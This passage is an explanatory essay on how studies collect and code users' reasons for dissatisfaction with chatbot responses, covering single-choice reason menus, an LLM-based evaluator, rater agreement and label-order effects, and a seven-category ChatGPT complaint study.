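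The menu also has no option for tone, though people do object to how an assistant communicates. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) sorted 621 cases of dissatisfaction with voice assistants into 25 categories, allowing several per case. A robotic or unnatural speaking style came up in 42.8% of cases, and slow responses in 23.0%. One person said that a lengthy response could make people lose focus and forget the task. These shares would not carry over to written plans, since a stilted voice and a long wait are much harder to ignore in speech. But *WildFeedback* (2024) classified signs of dissatisfaction in users' conversations with chatbots, and 7% of those signs concerned style.

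Refusals do fit an option, but they share it with other kinds of failure. If an assistant declines to suggest a diet for someone with diabetes, the user will probably choose "failure to satisfy the requirement". The same option covers a plan that ignores a budget, although fixing the refusal might mean changing the assistant's safety rules, while the plan might only need closer attention to the request.

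Participants answered a separate checkbox about factual errors for every response, whatever its score. This is better than adding "factually wrong" to the menu because it also records made-up information in responses that users otherwise liked. Researchers can then test whether responses with hallucinations get lower scores. According to the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, users often encountered hallucinations when they asked for specific weather forecasts or links to learning materials, for example.

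However, they cannot count the low scores that hallucinations caused. If a user gives a travel plan a 2, ticks the hallucination checkbox because of a made-up restaurant and chooses "unusable in practice", the restaurant is probably the reason, but the plan may also have needed a car the user doesn't have. If the user chooses "insufficient detail" instead, the error may not have affected the score. The checkbox also misses errors that the user didn't notice.

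Everything else goes under "other". Some of these complaints may be hard for even the user to identify precisely. *MonitrLLM* found 11 conversations, 24% of those it coded, in which users were dissatisfied but neither the transcript nor their notes pointed to a definite failure. One participant found a brainstorming response "really generic" but thought this was inevitable because the model knew so little about them. Another said a piece of writing "still sounded very AI". In a five-option menu, the first complaint might have become "insufficient detail" and the second "other", and later readers couldn't have told what either person meant.

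### "Insufficient detail" in the wording of score 3

The phrase "insufficient detail" appears twice on the form, first in the description of score 3 and then as a reason for giving it. A user who picks 3 has already described the response as lacking detail, so it is consistent to choose the same phrase from the menu. This probably increased the share of low scores attributed to detail, though that is an inference from the wording, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

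The wording of the score descriptions could also have affected which responses led users to the menu. Suppose a gift list describes each item thoroughly but contains only mugs. The list doesn't lack detail, so the description of score 3 doesn't fit it, but that of score 4, "helpful but still improvable", does. A user who follows the wording would give it a 4 and so couldn't choose "insufficient diversity". The description of score 2, "not sufficient for decision making", is also close to "unusable in practice", which could steer users towards that reason.

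A score of 3 is also labelled neutral. Wang and colleagues count it as dissatisfied when they test their evaluator, though their statistics table calls the low-scoring group "dissatisfied-or-neutral". A user who felt neutral still had to give a reason for dissatisfaction, and the menu had no option for "nothing in particular". Repeating the phrase in the score would be an easy answer for that user.

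Comparing the reasons for 3s with those for 1s and 2s would be a start, but more complaints about detail among the 3s would not show that the scale's wording caused them. Missing details may annoy people less than a plan that ignores what they asked for. A proper test would randomly give some users a scale that labels 3 only "neutral" and compare their reasons with those of users who saw the original wording.

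Neither paper reports how often users chose each of the five reasons, overall or by score, and even the simple comparison requires that breakdown. The size of the "other" category is therefore unknown, as is whether "insufficient detail" dominates users' answers. A count would have to come from the annotation files. Wang and colleagues state that their code and data are public.

The nearest published figures are the ratings of whole conversations in the larger collection.

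| What users rated | Lowest score (0) | Middle score (1) | Highest score (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 3.2% | 28.5% | 68.3% |
| Practical utility | 1.8% | 39.1% | 59.1% |
| Diversity | 3.0% | 27.8% | 69.2% |

Users marked down practical utility in 41% of conversations, detail in 32% and diversity in 31%. These figures give some reason to doubt that a lack of detail was the main problem. If the main complaints about single responses followed the same pattern, "unusable in practice" would be at least as common as "insufficient detail". The pattern may differ, because a conversation can end with a detailed plan after several sketchy ones, and because these ratings include conversations that users liked.

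These ratings show only that the assistants' plans fell short on practical utility more often. Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude from them that human users prioritised it, but a user can find a plan slightly impractical and care much more that it is boring.

### From the menu to an automatic evaluator

Wang and colleagues used the reasons to help a language model, Qwen3-8B, judge responses as a particular user would. They gave the model a written summary of each user's past ratings, which they call a memory, and did not train it on the labels.

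For example, to predict a user's satisfaction with travel plans, the model first read that user's conversations about recipes, gifts and learning a skill, along with the user's scores and reasons for low scores. It compared responses scored 3 or lower with those scored 4, and those scored 4 with those scored 5. From this it described how strict the user was, what they required that others might not, and what format they preferred. Its instructions were to avoid descriptions that would apply to everyone.

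Another prompt then gave the model this memory, the user's profile, the task, recent messages and the response to judge. The model first decided whether the response was good enough for a 4, then chose the exact score. It also had to choose a reason label, either "satisfied" or one of the five from the menu, and explain its decision in two to four sentences. A final step adjusted the scores to match how generously the user had rated past responses.

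The evaluator detected dissatisfied users better than the alternatives did, but still not well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of low-rated responses it caught with the share of its warnings that were correct, was 0.37 on 6,474 responses. The best evaluator without access to the user's history scored 0.30. Labelling every response as dissatisfying would have scored about 0.27, if low scores were as common in this test set as in the full data. Predicting what individuals will like is difficult for stronger models too. Balepur and colleagues gave four such models definitions, examples and the users' own context, but none predicted satisfaction with personalised literature reviews better than always guessing the more common answer.

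In a test on 20 users, the memory raised the F1 score from 0.05 to 0.35, before any adjustment of the scores. But the memory drew on scores, reasons and whole conversations, and Wang and colleagues did not try leaving out only the reasons. The experiment therefore does not show whether asking users for a reason improved the predictions.

When Wang and colleagues inspected the evaluator's output for low-scoring responses, they found that its reason labels were biased towards "insufficient detail". They give no error rate for the labels, so the size of the bias is unknown. They describe three cases:

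- A user gave a response a 3 for insufficient detail. The evaluator chose the same score and reason, and mentioned missing lodging, transport and timetable details.
- In the budget case, the evaluator blamed a lack of detail instead of the unmet requirement. Wang and colleagues say that near misses like this were more common than matches.
- A user who was planning an anniversary gift gave a response a 2 for failing to satisfy the requirement. The evaluator gave it a 3 and chose the same reason, but its explanation was about travel preferences and language learning, which came from the user's other conversations.

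Comparing labels isn't enough to check an explanation. An automatic comparison would count the anniversary case as a success, even though the evaluator was describing the wrong task. The first case is also weaker than it looks, because the user's label confirms that details were missing but not that they concerned lodging or transport.

Wang and colleagues did not score the explanations systematically, because the data contain no reasons in the users' own words to compare them with. They treat the explanations as a by-product and recommend having people judge them before relying on them. Written comments from users on even a few hundred low-rated responses would have been enough to test them.

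The bias could have several causes. The wording of score 3 could have influenced the evaluator, but only through the reasons in the memory, because the prompt for judging a response does not contain that wording. A simpler explanation is that almost any plan could include more detail, so a model looking for a fault can almost always find that one, whereas to recognise an unmet requirement it has to work out what the user cared about. The model also saw only the five previous messages, so by the user's fourth request it could no longer see the first one, or any conditions stated there unless the task description repeated them. The researchers inspected the labels of only this small model, and a stronger one might choose reasons differently.

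The benchmark reports only scores. Wang and colleagues had seven newer models respond at 300 points in the old conversations and used the evaluator to estimate each user's satisfaction. It predicted dissatisfaction with 1.3% of responses from Kimi K2.6, the best performer, and 13.7% from MiniMax M2.7, the worst. A developer might then use the reason labels to find out what was wrong with MiniMax's responses. Given the bias, the labels would probably indicate a need for more detail, whether or not users wanted it.

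### One rating per response

These reasons are self-reports, so researchers cannot calculate ordinary inter-annotator agreement for them. Even two participants with the same task had different conversations, because each wrote their own messages and got different responses.

Wang and colleagues could have hired outsiders to read the conversations and choose a reason. That would show how much of a user's complaint a reader can see, but a difference between the reader's choice and the user's would not show that the user had chosen carelessly. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026), which tries to detect dissatisfaction from users' next messages, also treats users' own reports as the correct answer. It notes that satisfaction depends on people's preferences as well as response quality.

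The closest substitute is a test-retest study, in which annotators label some of the same items again after a delay, without seeing their first answers. For PersTurnBench, participants could reread some of the responses they had rated low a few weeks later and choose a reason again. Kappa would then measure agreement between a user's first and second choices instead of between two people's choices.

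The pattern of changes would matter as much as their number. If users often switched between "insufficient detail" and "failure to satisfy the requirement" but rarely moved to or from "insufficient diversity", the first two options probably overlap for them. If they switched among all the options, they may have clicked at random or forgotten what bothered them. The rate at which users repeated their own choices would also set a fairer target for the evaluator. If that rate were only 70%, an evaluator that matched 65% of the original labels would be doing about as well as one could expect.

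Language researchers rarely check whether people give the same label twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive reported such a check. Repeat labelling may help separate real differences of opinion from random error, since a person with an unusual but firm opinion should give the same answer twice. But researchers have not agreed on how long to wait before asking again. Users who choose again the next day may remember their answer, while after a few months they may have forgotten why they wanted the plan. The second round also takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that tired or distracted annotators may become careless.

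A changed answer may not be a mistake. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated how subjective some texts were, then rated a subset again. Their second scores correlated with their own first scores at only 0.58 and 0.42, but the two sets of second scores correlated with each other at 0.68. Random carelessness would not make two people agree more, so their standards had probably shifted in the same direction. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared annotators' labels for the same texts before and after a longer annotation job to measure how much they learned from it.

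Some users of a planning assistant will try the plan between the two rounds and can learn from doing so. Someone who first complained of missing detail may have cooked the dinner and found that the oven was too small for two of the dishes. If that user chose "unusable in practice" the second time, the answers would be inconsistent because the user had learned more about the plan. A repeat study should therefore ask whether the user has acted on the plan since the first rating.

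## What happens when each failure may have only one reason

When a form allows only one reason, as the five-option menu in PersTurnBench does, the data don't show which other reasons also applied. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) measured how much this limit can change the counts. The study covers language models' reasoning errors in mathematics problems, not dissatisfied users, but it recorded the evidence for every category before giving each failure a single label, so the labels can be reassigned under a different rule.

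### From evidence to a single label

Madhu Sudhan Rao Beesetty, who works at PayPal, had twelve models solve school-level word problems in eleven languages. This produced 2,316 usable responses, 1,546 of them wrong. The 22 problems had limited variety because they all came from eight basic structures with different numbers filled in.

One of the twelve models, Claude Sonnet 5, also inspected all the responses. It compared each response with the correct answer, then looked for evidence of three kinds of failure. For each kind, it had to quote the evidence or write "none".

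- Compositional collapse: the model notices a required part of the problem, then drops or misapplies it.
- Reasoning drift: the model starts correctly, but a later step introduces an error that affects the rest.
- Format instability: the model breaks a required output format. This applied only to some of the problems.

A program then checked the categories in a fixed order, starting with collapse, and labeled each failure with the first category that had any evidence. Failures with no evidence for any category went into a residual category.

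Collapse and drift overlap in meaning. Suppose a machine makes 10 parts an hour for three hours, then 6 an hour for two. A chatbot's response mentions the slower rate but uses 10 for all five hours, giving a total of 50 instead of 42. This fits collapse, because the response drops a part of the problem it had mentioned, and also drift, because it starts correctly and goes wrong later.

### How the order of the tests changes the ranking

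The same thing can happen with reasons for dissatisfaction. In this invented example, ten poor responses fall into two categories, and five fit both.

| Reasons that apply | Responses | Label if the program tests detail first | Label if it tests the request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient detail only | 3 | Insufficient detail | Insufficient detail |
| Fails the request only | 2 | Fails the request | Fails the request |
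| Both | 5 | Insufficient detail | Fails the request |
| Result | 10 | 8 detail, 2 request | 3 detail, 7 request |

Both columns are based on the same responses and evidence, but the first result suggests making responses longer and the second suggests following requests more closely. "Insufficient detail" applies to eight responses and is the only reason for three of them, so it can get anywhere from three to eight labels. This range widens as more responses have two or more reasons.

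In Beesetty's data, 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and nearly all of these combined collapse with drift. The three tests can run in six orders, and collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures depending on the order. Collapse was the most common category in three orders, and drift was the most common in the other three. Testing drift before collapse changed the most common category for eleven of the twelve models.

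The order in which the program tests for reasons also affects comparisons between models, because reasons co-occur more often for some models than for others. When the program tested collapse first, Neural-Chat-7b had the highest share of collapse (90.2% of its failures) and Claude Sonnet 5 the second lowest (62.5%). When it tested drift first, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest share of collapse, at 51.6%. Neural-Chat-7b's share was at most 26.1%, since drift made up 73.9% of its failures. Neural-Chat-7b got almost every problem wrong, and overlap was more common among weak models. But among the eight models that solved at least 10% of the problems, 38.7% of failures still had evidence for more than one category.

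*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) found the same effect without a language model judging the failures. The study tested how compressing small Polish language models affects their use of software tools. A program gave each failure one label based on automatic error tags, checking first for a wrong final answer. It labelled 130 of one model's 140 failures as arithmetic errors, but reversing the order of its rules would have changed 101 of the 140 labels.

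Prejzner also describes a case where a single label makes sense. Another model wrote a tool's name in the wrong field, so the system rejected the command and the tool never ran. The mistake produced two tags, one for the invalid command and one for the missing tool call, and counting both would make it look like two problems. The rules gave priority to the invalid command, which was the cause, but would have done so even if the errors had been unrelated.

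### Agreement on the answer but not the reason

Beesetty also asked native speakers, one for each language, to review 179 responses. They judged whether the final answer was right and, if it was wrong, whether the model had spotted an important detail but later ignored or misused it (collapse). They agreed closely with the inspector about the answer, with a kappa of 0.932. But on the 142 responses they judged wrong, kappa for collapse was only 0.093.

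| | Reviewer: collapse | Reviewer: not collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector: collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Inspector: not collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They gave the same label to 72 of the 142 responses, or 50.7%, when chance alone would have produced 45.7%. Agreement was therefore low even before correcting for chance, unlike in cases where kappa is low despite high agreement.

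The category might have been too vague to apply consistently, or the inspector might have been applying it differently from people. To find out, Beesetty asked a second native speaker of each language to label the 142 wrong answers. These reviewers marked 21 "unclear". On the other 121, kappa was 0.659 between the two rounds of human reviewers and at most 0.094 between either round and the inspector. Counting every "unclear" as collapse would reduce agreement between the human rounds to 0.467, still much higher than either round's agreement with the inspector. People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently, though some responses were hard to classify.

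A team that had compared the model with only one person might have dropped a usable category. The same applies to dissatisfaction reasons. If a model and an annotator disagree about "insufficient detail", a second annotator can help show whether the problem is the label or how the model uses it.

### What matching the instructions changed

The inspector and the human reviewers had received different instructions:

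- The inspector's definition of collapse covered parts of the problem that a model had "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' definition covered only those it had noticed.
- The inspector had to search every response for every kind of failure. The reviewers answered one question about collapse, and only for wrong answers in the first round.
- The reviewers saw an example of collapse, but the inspector did not.
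- The inspector's instructions told it to judge against the reference answer.

Beesetty then gave the same model the reviewers' instructions word for word. Its agreement with the second round of reviewers rose from a kappa of 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 responses that it and both rounds of reviewers could classify. It now labelled 44.3% of these responses as collapse, close to the reviewers' rates. Its new labels matched its earlier ones with a kappa of only 0.197. Most of its earlier disagreement with the reviewers therefore came from the instructions, not from an inability to apply the category.

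The experiment changed the definition, the example and the form of the question at once, so it cannot show which made the difference. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) provide more direct evidence about definitions. The three political science doctoral students labelled 100 texts, then rewrote the guidelines with clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. When they labelled the texts again, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent language models also agreed more closely with them under the new guidelines, but two small, older models did worse. Some of the students' improvement may have come from practice, because they wrote the guidelines themselves and labelled the same texts twice.

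Examples can also make people agree on too narrow a meaning. Both rounds of Beesetty's reviewers saw the same example, in which a model calculates a quantity and then leaves it out of the final step. They may have agreed partly because they looked for that mistake. If the only example of "insufficient detail" in a chatbot guideline is a travel plan without prices, annotators may agree about missing prices but overlook missing opening hours. Several different examples, including some that almost fit but don't, would make the category's boundary clearer.

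The kappas may not carry over to dissatisfaction reasons. The study had one author, who also reviewed the Telugu responses, and it tested agreement on only one main category in problems with eight structures. The effect of label order is more general, because whenever several reasons apply to the same response and a fixed order picks one, changing the order can change the counts.

### Four checks before comparing failure rates

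Beesetty recommends four checks:

- Change the order of the tests. If the most common category changes, report the share of failures with any evidence for each category instead.
- Report how often several categories apply to the same failure.
- Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases. Beesetty's first results, from six languages, suggested that people and the inspector found collapse about equally often (58.6% and 62.1%). But the languages that came back first were those in which the models performed best.
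- If one annotator uses a category much more often than another, look at the items responsible before reporting a general bias.

The last check revealed a translation error in two of the problems. Overall, the inspector applied the collapse label 1.81 times as often as the first round of reviewers did, but the ratio was 4.18 for these two problems and 1.17 for the rest. Both problems asked about spotted puppies, and the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots on one owner's puppies. The reference answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%. Models that answered 11% had solved the problem as written, yet the inspector labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese responses as collapse. The first round of reviewers gave four of them that label, and the second gave it to eight.

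The first two checks require a record of every reason that applied to each failure, which a single-choice form doesn't provide. A developer could collect this record by asking a random subset of users a separate yes-or-no question about each reason.

### A priority or an arbitrary choice?

Defenders of single choice could object that Beesetty's program tests categories in the same order every time, whereas a person can decide which problem matters most in each case. If the Lisbon plan has no prices and also puts the hotel an hour outside the city, the user may care much more about the missing prices. Choosing a primary reason would record that priority, which would be lost if the user ticked both boxes.

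This is a good argument for asking for a primary reason, but the answers alone don't show whether users chose by importance. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that when raters must choose one option although several seem reasonable, researchers generally cannot work out from the choices which other options raters would have accepted, even if the raters make no mistakes. The exception is a form that gives every combination of reasons its own option. If 80 users choose "insufficient detail", that may have been each user's only complaint, or they may all have had a second one. Asking users to tick every reason that applies and then pick the main one would distinguish these cases.

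Changing the order of the options would test whether position affects the choice. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, found such an effect in a US survey that asked people to choose the three most desirable qualities in a child from a list of 13. About two-thirds saw the usual list and the rest saw it in reverse. Good manners came first on the usual list, and 26.4% chose it. Only 10.1% chose it when it came last, and it fell from fifth to eleventh in popularity. Honesty also lost support when it moved down the list, from 65.7% to 48.4%, but it remained the most popular choice.

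The order effect was much weaker when people chose the single most desirable quality, and it may be smaller still on a five-option menu. Krosnick and Alwin expect order to matter most when a list is long and several options seem almost equally suitable. A short menu avoids the problem of length, but overlapping reasons can still seem almost equally suitable. Even if the order is random, the reason a user picks may depend on the order they saw, which matters when a model uses those labels to learn what a particular person wants.

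A user could also pass this test without reporting a priority, for example by always choosing "insufficient detail" because it fits almost anything. In a stronger test, users who ticked two reasons and named one as primary would rate a revised response that fixed only one of the two problems, chosen at random. If the primary reason reflects what matters most, fixing that problem should raise ratings more on average than fixing the other.

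Clear rules can also make a single label more meaningful. *AgentRx* (2026) labels only the step at which an AI agent's failure becomes unrecoverable, and three annotators reached near-perfect agreement on 30 failed runs. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gives priority to the point where the responsible defect entered the process, if the evidence shows it, but accepts that other causes may have contributed. These rules depend on what happened in each case, unlike the fixed order in Beesetty's program.

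Studies of multilingual mathematics errors differ in how many labels they allow for each response. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) had a model label only the most critical mistake. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) allowed several labels and found that misunderstanding the language often led to faulty logic. Several labels can record both mistakes, but they don't show which came first unless someone also records the order.

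Dissatisfaction has no obvious equivalent of an unrecoverable step, and the first problem in a response may not be the one that bothers the user most. But the form can still define "primary" by asking "Which change would have improved your rating most?" This gives users a clearer basis for choosing than "What was the primary reason?", and the test with revised responses could check their answers.

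## Seven categories with a written explanation beside them

If a form asks for both a category and a written explanation, researchers can check one against the other. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, collected both for people's past conversations with ChatGPT for work, study or hobbies. All the conversations they analysed used GPT-3.5, so the counts apply to an assistant from 2023.

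### What participants filled in

Participants looked through their last 30 days of ChatGPT history for conversations with at least one disappointing response and submitted links to them. They stated the purpose of each conversation and how well they remembered it. Then they selected each disappointing response and:

- rated their overall dissatisfaction from 1 (a little dissatisfied) to 10 (extremely dissatisfied)
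- ticked one or more of seven categories, or described a reason of their own
- gave each ticked category its own rating from 1 to 10
- explained their dissatisfaction in their own words
- picked out any later message in which they had tried to fix the problem, described what they had tried and rated how well it worked

Separate ratings show which problem mattered more, which multi-select doesn't. Someone who gives accuracy an 8 and format a 3 has ranked the two without having to drop either. An analyst could treat the highest-rated category as the primary reason, except where two are tied. Kim and colleagues publish only the average rating for each category, so their paper doesn't show how often each one was rated highest.

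### From 59 papers to seven categories

Kim and colleagues built the list from research papers before they collected any complaints. They searched for work on the challenges and limitations of language models, followed citations to find more, and had 866 papers after removing duplicates. They then excluded papers that covered only technical limitations, the difficulty of tuning models, or potential risks such as loss of privacy, which left 59.

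Two of the researchers independently coded the problems that these papers described. They compared and merged their codes until they had 19, and the whole team grouped these into seven categories.

| Category | Problems it covers |
|---|---|
| Intent understanding | Misses the user's intent, instruction or context; disappointing tone |
| Content depth and originality | Too general, unoriginal or short of information |
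| Information accuracy | Errors, outdated knowledge, inconsistency, poor reasoning, made-up content, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) |
| Transparency | Hard to see the reasoning or evidence behind the response |
| Refusal to answer | Avoids opinions or controversial topics; declines because of outdated knowledge |
| Content ethics and integrity | Unlawful, harmful or biased content |
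| Response format and attitude | Disappointing tone, excessive length, sycophancy |

Tone, sycophancy and outdated knowledge each appear in two categories, so the categories are not mutually exclusive. Outdated knowledge is easy to classify because ChatGPT either gave an old answer (accuracy) or declined to answer (refusal). Tone is harder to classify because if a user asks for a casual email and gets a stiff one, ChatGPT has both ignored an instruction and used the wrong tone. The descriptions participants saw mention tone only under format, which may have reduced the confusion.

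Length can cause the same problem, even though it has only one code. One user in the data asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, marked the response as dissatisfying and replied "SHORTER". The complaint is about format, but Instagram bios have to be short, so ChatGPT had also missed the context. A user who ticked both categories would record one complaint twice.

The research papers were also a poor guide to what users would complain about. Kim and colleagues list 19 papers on biased content and five on overly long responses, but participants ticked the ethics category four times and the format category 106 times. They may have overlooked some biased responses, since bias is harder to notice than length. Still, the list based on the literature gave a rare complaint its own category and combined length, tone and structure in another. The 106 ticks therefore don't show how many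 people wanted shorter responses, but a researcher could find out by coding the written explanations.

### From 511 responses to 377

Kim and colleagues used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 107 people, who submitted 307 conversations with 511 disappointing responses. The researchers removed one participant whose answers contradicted each other, along with 20 conversations and 16 individual responses.

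Seven of the 20 conversations were for fun or testing, five were ones the participant barely remembered, four were more than 30 days old and four used GPT-4. For seven of the 16 responses, the researchers couldn't see why the user was dissatisfied, even after reading the conversation and the explanation. For five, the complaint had nothing to do with the message that was supposed to fix it. Three complaints were about error messages, and one participant's score contradicted the reason given for it.

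The final dataset has 377 responses in 249 conversations from 94 people. The published rules explain at most 41 of the 58 missing conversations: the 20 that were excluded, up to five from the excluded participant, and up to 16 eliminated by removing 16 responses. Anyone reproducing the filtering would need to know what happened to the other 17 or more.

### Ticks, responses and people

Participants ticked the seven categories 522 times for the 377 responses. The paper gives each category's share of the ticks, and the table adds each category's share of the responses, calculated from the same counts.

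| Category | Ticks | Share of 522 ticks | Share of 377 responses | Average severity (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent understanding | 168 | 32.2% | 44.6% | 5.56 |
| Content depth and originality | 107 | 20.5% | 28.4% | 5.09 |
| Response format and attitude | 106 | 20.3% | 28.1% | 6.14 |
| Information accuracy | 83 | 15.9% | 22.0% | 6.52 |
| Transparency | 27 | 5.2% | 7.2% | 4.81 |
| Refusal to answer | 27 | 5.2% | 7.2% | 6.37 |
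| Content ethics and integrity | 4 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 6.25 |

Users reported that the chatbot misunderstood their intent in almost 45% of the disappointing responses. Many responses had more than one reason, so the shares of responses add up to 138%, and intent makes up only 32% of all the reasons reported. A developer who sees only the 32% might underestimate how many responses misunderstood the user.

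A category's share of ticks can also change when the number of responses with that problem doesn't. Suppose a redesigned form led users to tick one extra category for each of the 168 responses with an intent complaint. The total would rise to 690 ticks, and intent's share of them would fall to 24%. The share of responses with an intent complaint would stay at 45%, so it is the better figure for comparing forms or models.

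Some participants submitted many more responses than others, so Kim and colleagues also calculated the share of each participant's responses that fell into each category, then averaged these shares to count everyone equally. Intent came to 47% by this measure, close to its share of all responses. Depth rose from 28% to 33%, so people who submitted few responses tended to complain about depth more often than those who submitted many.

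None of these figures includes "other". The researchers moved 14 "other" entries into named categories but don't report how many remained in "other". That number would have helped readers judge how well the list covered users' complaints.

Users often ticked intent together with other reasons. When they ticked transparency or ethics, they also ticked intent more than half the time. A good deal of this overlap would occur by chance, because users ticked intent for 45% of all the responses. The category is also broad enough to fit most failures, since a vague or incorrect answer is rarely what the user intended.

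### Why the most common complaint was not the most severe

Intent was the most common complaint but ranked fifth for average severity, while accuracy was the fourth most common and had the highest severity. Average severity includes only the cases in which someone ticked the category, so it doesn't measure how common a complaint is. A broad category such as intent probably includes many slight misunderstandings, which lower its average.

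Users also report only the errors they notice. Someone may discover a wrong figure because it caused trouble at work but never notice a harmless error, which therefore never receives a low severity score. By contrast, users can easily tell when a response is too general, even if that hardly matters to them. Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, accuracy complaints would look more severe than inaccuracies are on average.

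Participants who rated their knowledge of language models highly gave 17.4% of their ticks to accuracy, compared with 11.8% among those who reported little knowledge. They gave a smaller share to depth, 17.7% compared with 27.0%. The paper's abstract reverses the accuracy result, but its table and main text both give these figures. Knowledgeable users may have been better at finding errors, or they may have used ChatGPT for tasks where errors were more likely.

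To decide what to fix first, a developer could multiply each count by its average severity. Intent still ranks first by a wide margin, with 934 points. Format gets 651 and depth 545, although their counts are almost the same. Accuracy, at 541, is now almost level with depth. This method treats two complaints rated 3 as equal to one rated 6, which may be wrong if a serious error makes someone stop using the product.

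Small differences in severity shouldn't affect such decisions. Kim and colleagues report a significant difference only between accuracy and depth. Even in that test, they treated every rating as independent, although one person could supply several and some people give higher scores than others. The ethics average is based on four ratings.

### Categories corrected from the explanations

Two of the researchers read all the data and changed a category only when both agreed. They made two kinds of correction:

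- If a user had chosen "other" but the explanation fitted a named category that the user hadn't ticked, they moved the entry there. They did this 14 times.
- If a user had ticked only one category and the explanation and conversation clearly fitted a different one, they replaced it. They did this 11 times.

| Category | Moved in from "other" | Moved in from a named category | Moved out | Net change |
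|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent understanding | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Content depth and originality | 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Information accuracy | 3 | 3 | 3 | +3 |
| Response format and attitude | 5 | 5 | 0 | +10 |

The 25 corrections affected about 5% of the final ticks. The intent total stayed the same because six entries left the category and six joined it. Format changed most. Assuming that all the corrected entries are in the final dataset, format would have had 96 ticks and depth 106 without the corrections, but with them the two were practically tied.

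The corrections added ten entries to the format category and removed none, which suggests that some participants didn't recognise it as the right category for their complaint. Its name, "response format and attitude", may be part of the reason, since a user annoyed by a long response might not think of length as format. Separate options for length and tone might have made some of the corrections unnecessary. The numbers are small, but the problem would not have been visible without the written explanations.

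Recoding "other" is routine in surveys. Sport England, a public body that promotes sport, assigns activities that people entered under "other" to its list of codes. A program codes answers that exactly match a code's wording, and people code the rest. Their decisions go into a master list that the program uses in later rounds. This works for sports because the same answer nearly always means the same activity. A comment such as "not what I wanted" could mean a different complaint each time, so someone has to read the conversation as well.

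The 11 replacements don't give an error rate for users' choices. The researchers replaced a category only if it was the sole one ticked, so a wrong tick beside a correct one stayed in the data. They also didn't add categories that a user had described but not ticked. Because they worked from the user's answers, they may have accepted choices they wouldn't have made themselves. A researcher could estimate how often people disagree by coding a random sample of explanations without seeing the ticks.

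Even so, Kim and colleagues are fairly open about their corrections. They state their rules, count the moves between categories and provide examples in supplementary material, but they don't report how often the two researchers disagreed before reaching a consensus. For comparison, *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* examined 956 articles in four leading psychology journals and found that 21% used open-ended data coded by people. Only about a third of those gave enough detail for readers to repeat or evaluate the coding.

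### Whether to overrule the user

A user's category may need correcting because users know what bothered them but may not know how the researchers define each category. Suppose someone ticks "information accuracy" and writes, "I asked for three paragraphs and got ten." The complaint is about length, so intent or format fits it better. Leaving it under accuracy would send a developer looking for a factual error that may not exist.

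However, the explanation may be incomplete. The same user might have ticked "accuracy" because of an error, then written about the length because it was more irritating. They could have thought the tick made it unnecessary to mention the error. The researchers, as third parties, may also replace the user's complaint with the one they would have had themselves.

The explanation also may not show what originally caused the dissatisfaction. *Please explain your response*, a guide to analysing comments that accompany closed answers, addresses the worry that people invent their reasons afterwards. A participant explaining a disappointment from three weeks earlier could do this, and the category they have just ticked might influence the reason they give.

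Correcting the user's category is reasonable when the aim is to count complaints under consistent definitions and the comment plainly contradicts the label. If both might be true, adding a second category is safer than replacing the first. In either case, the original choice should stay in the data because it shows how users understand the labels. It is best to ask while the user is still there. For example, a form could detect that a comment is about length and offer to add "format".

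When Kim and colleagues moved a problem to a different category, they transferred the user's severity rating with it, so someone who rated an "accuracy" problem as an 8 may now appear to have rated a "format" problem as an 8. This is fine if the user picked the wrong name for the problem. But if the user was rating accuracy, the average for format now includes a score given for accuracy.

Kim and colleagues removed seven complaints they found unconvincing, which overruled users more completely than any change of category. A person can dislike a response for reasons that two readers don't see, and such complaints may reveal a gap in the list. The researchers had some reason to be suspicious, since they paid participants for each extra complaint. Flagging the seven cases instead would have let other researchers decide whether to include them.

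### Prompting, memory and pay

Participants read the category descriptions before they searched their histories, as examples of what might count as dissatisfaction. This probably helped them remember more cases, but as in the survey experiments, the list may also have suggested answers and kept other complaints from coming to mind. So the small number of "other" entries that needed recoding is weak evidence that the list was complete. Showing the descriptions to a random half of the participants would have shown how much they influenced the choice of examples.

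Memory is a smaller problem than in most surveys of past experience, because participants could reread the conversation. They still had to recall how annoyed they had been up to 30 days earlier. By then some knew whether the response had caused problems, so their severity ratings may partly reflect the consequences.

Participants earned £6 for two conversations with at least one disappointing response each. They earned another £0.75 for each additional disappointing response and £1.50 for each additional conversation, up to five conversations in total. This cap did not restrict the number of responses they could report within each conversation. The payments fairly compensated people for filling in a long form, but also encouraged them to submit mild complaints or report the same problem in several consecutive responses.

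The counts therefore describe the complaints people chose to submit and can't measure how often ChatGPT disappointed its users. Some categories are also closely tied to the systems of 2023. For example, the description of a refusal quotes the phrase "As a language model, I am not capable", so a user who got a polite refusal in different words might have chosen another category.

### Reusing only the yes-or-no label

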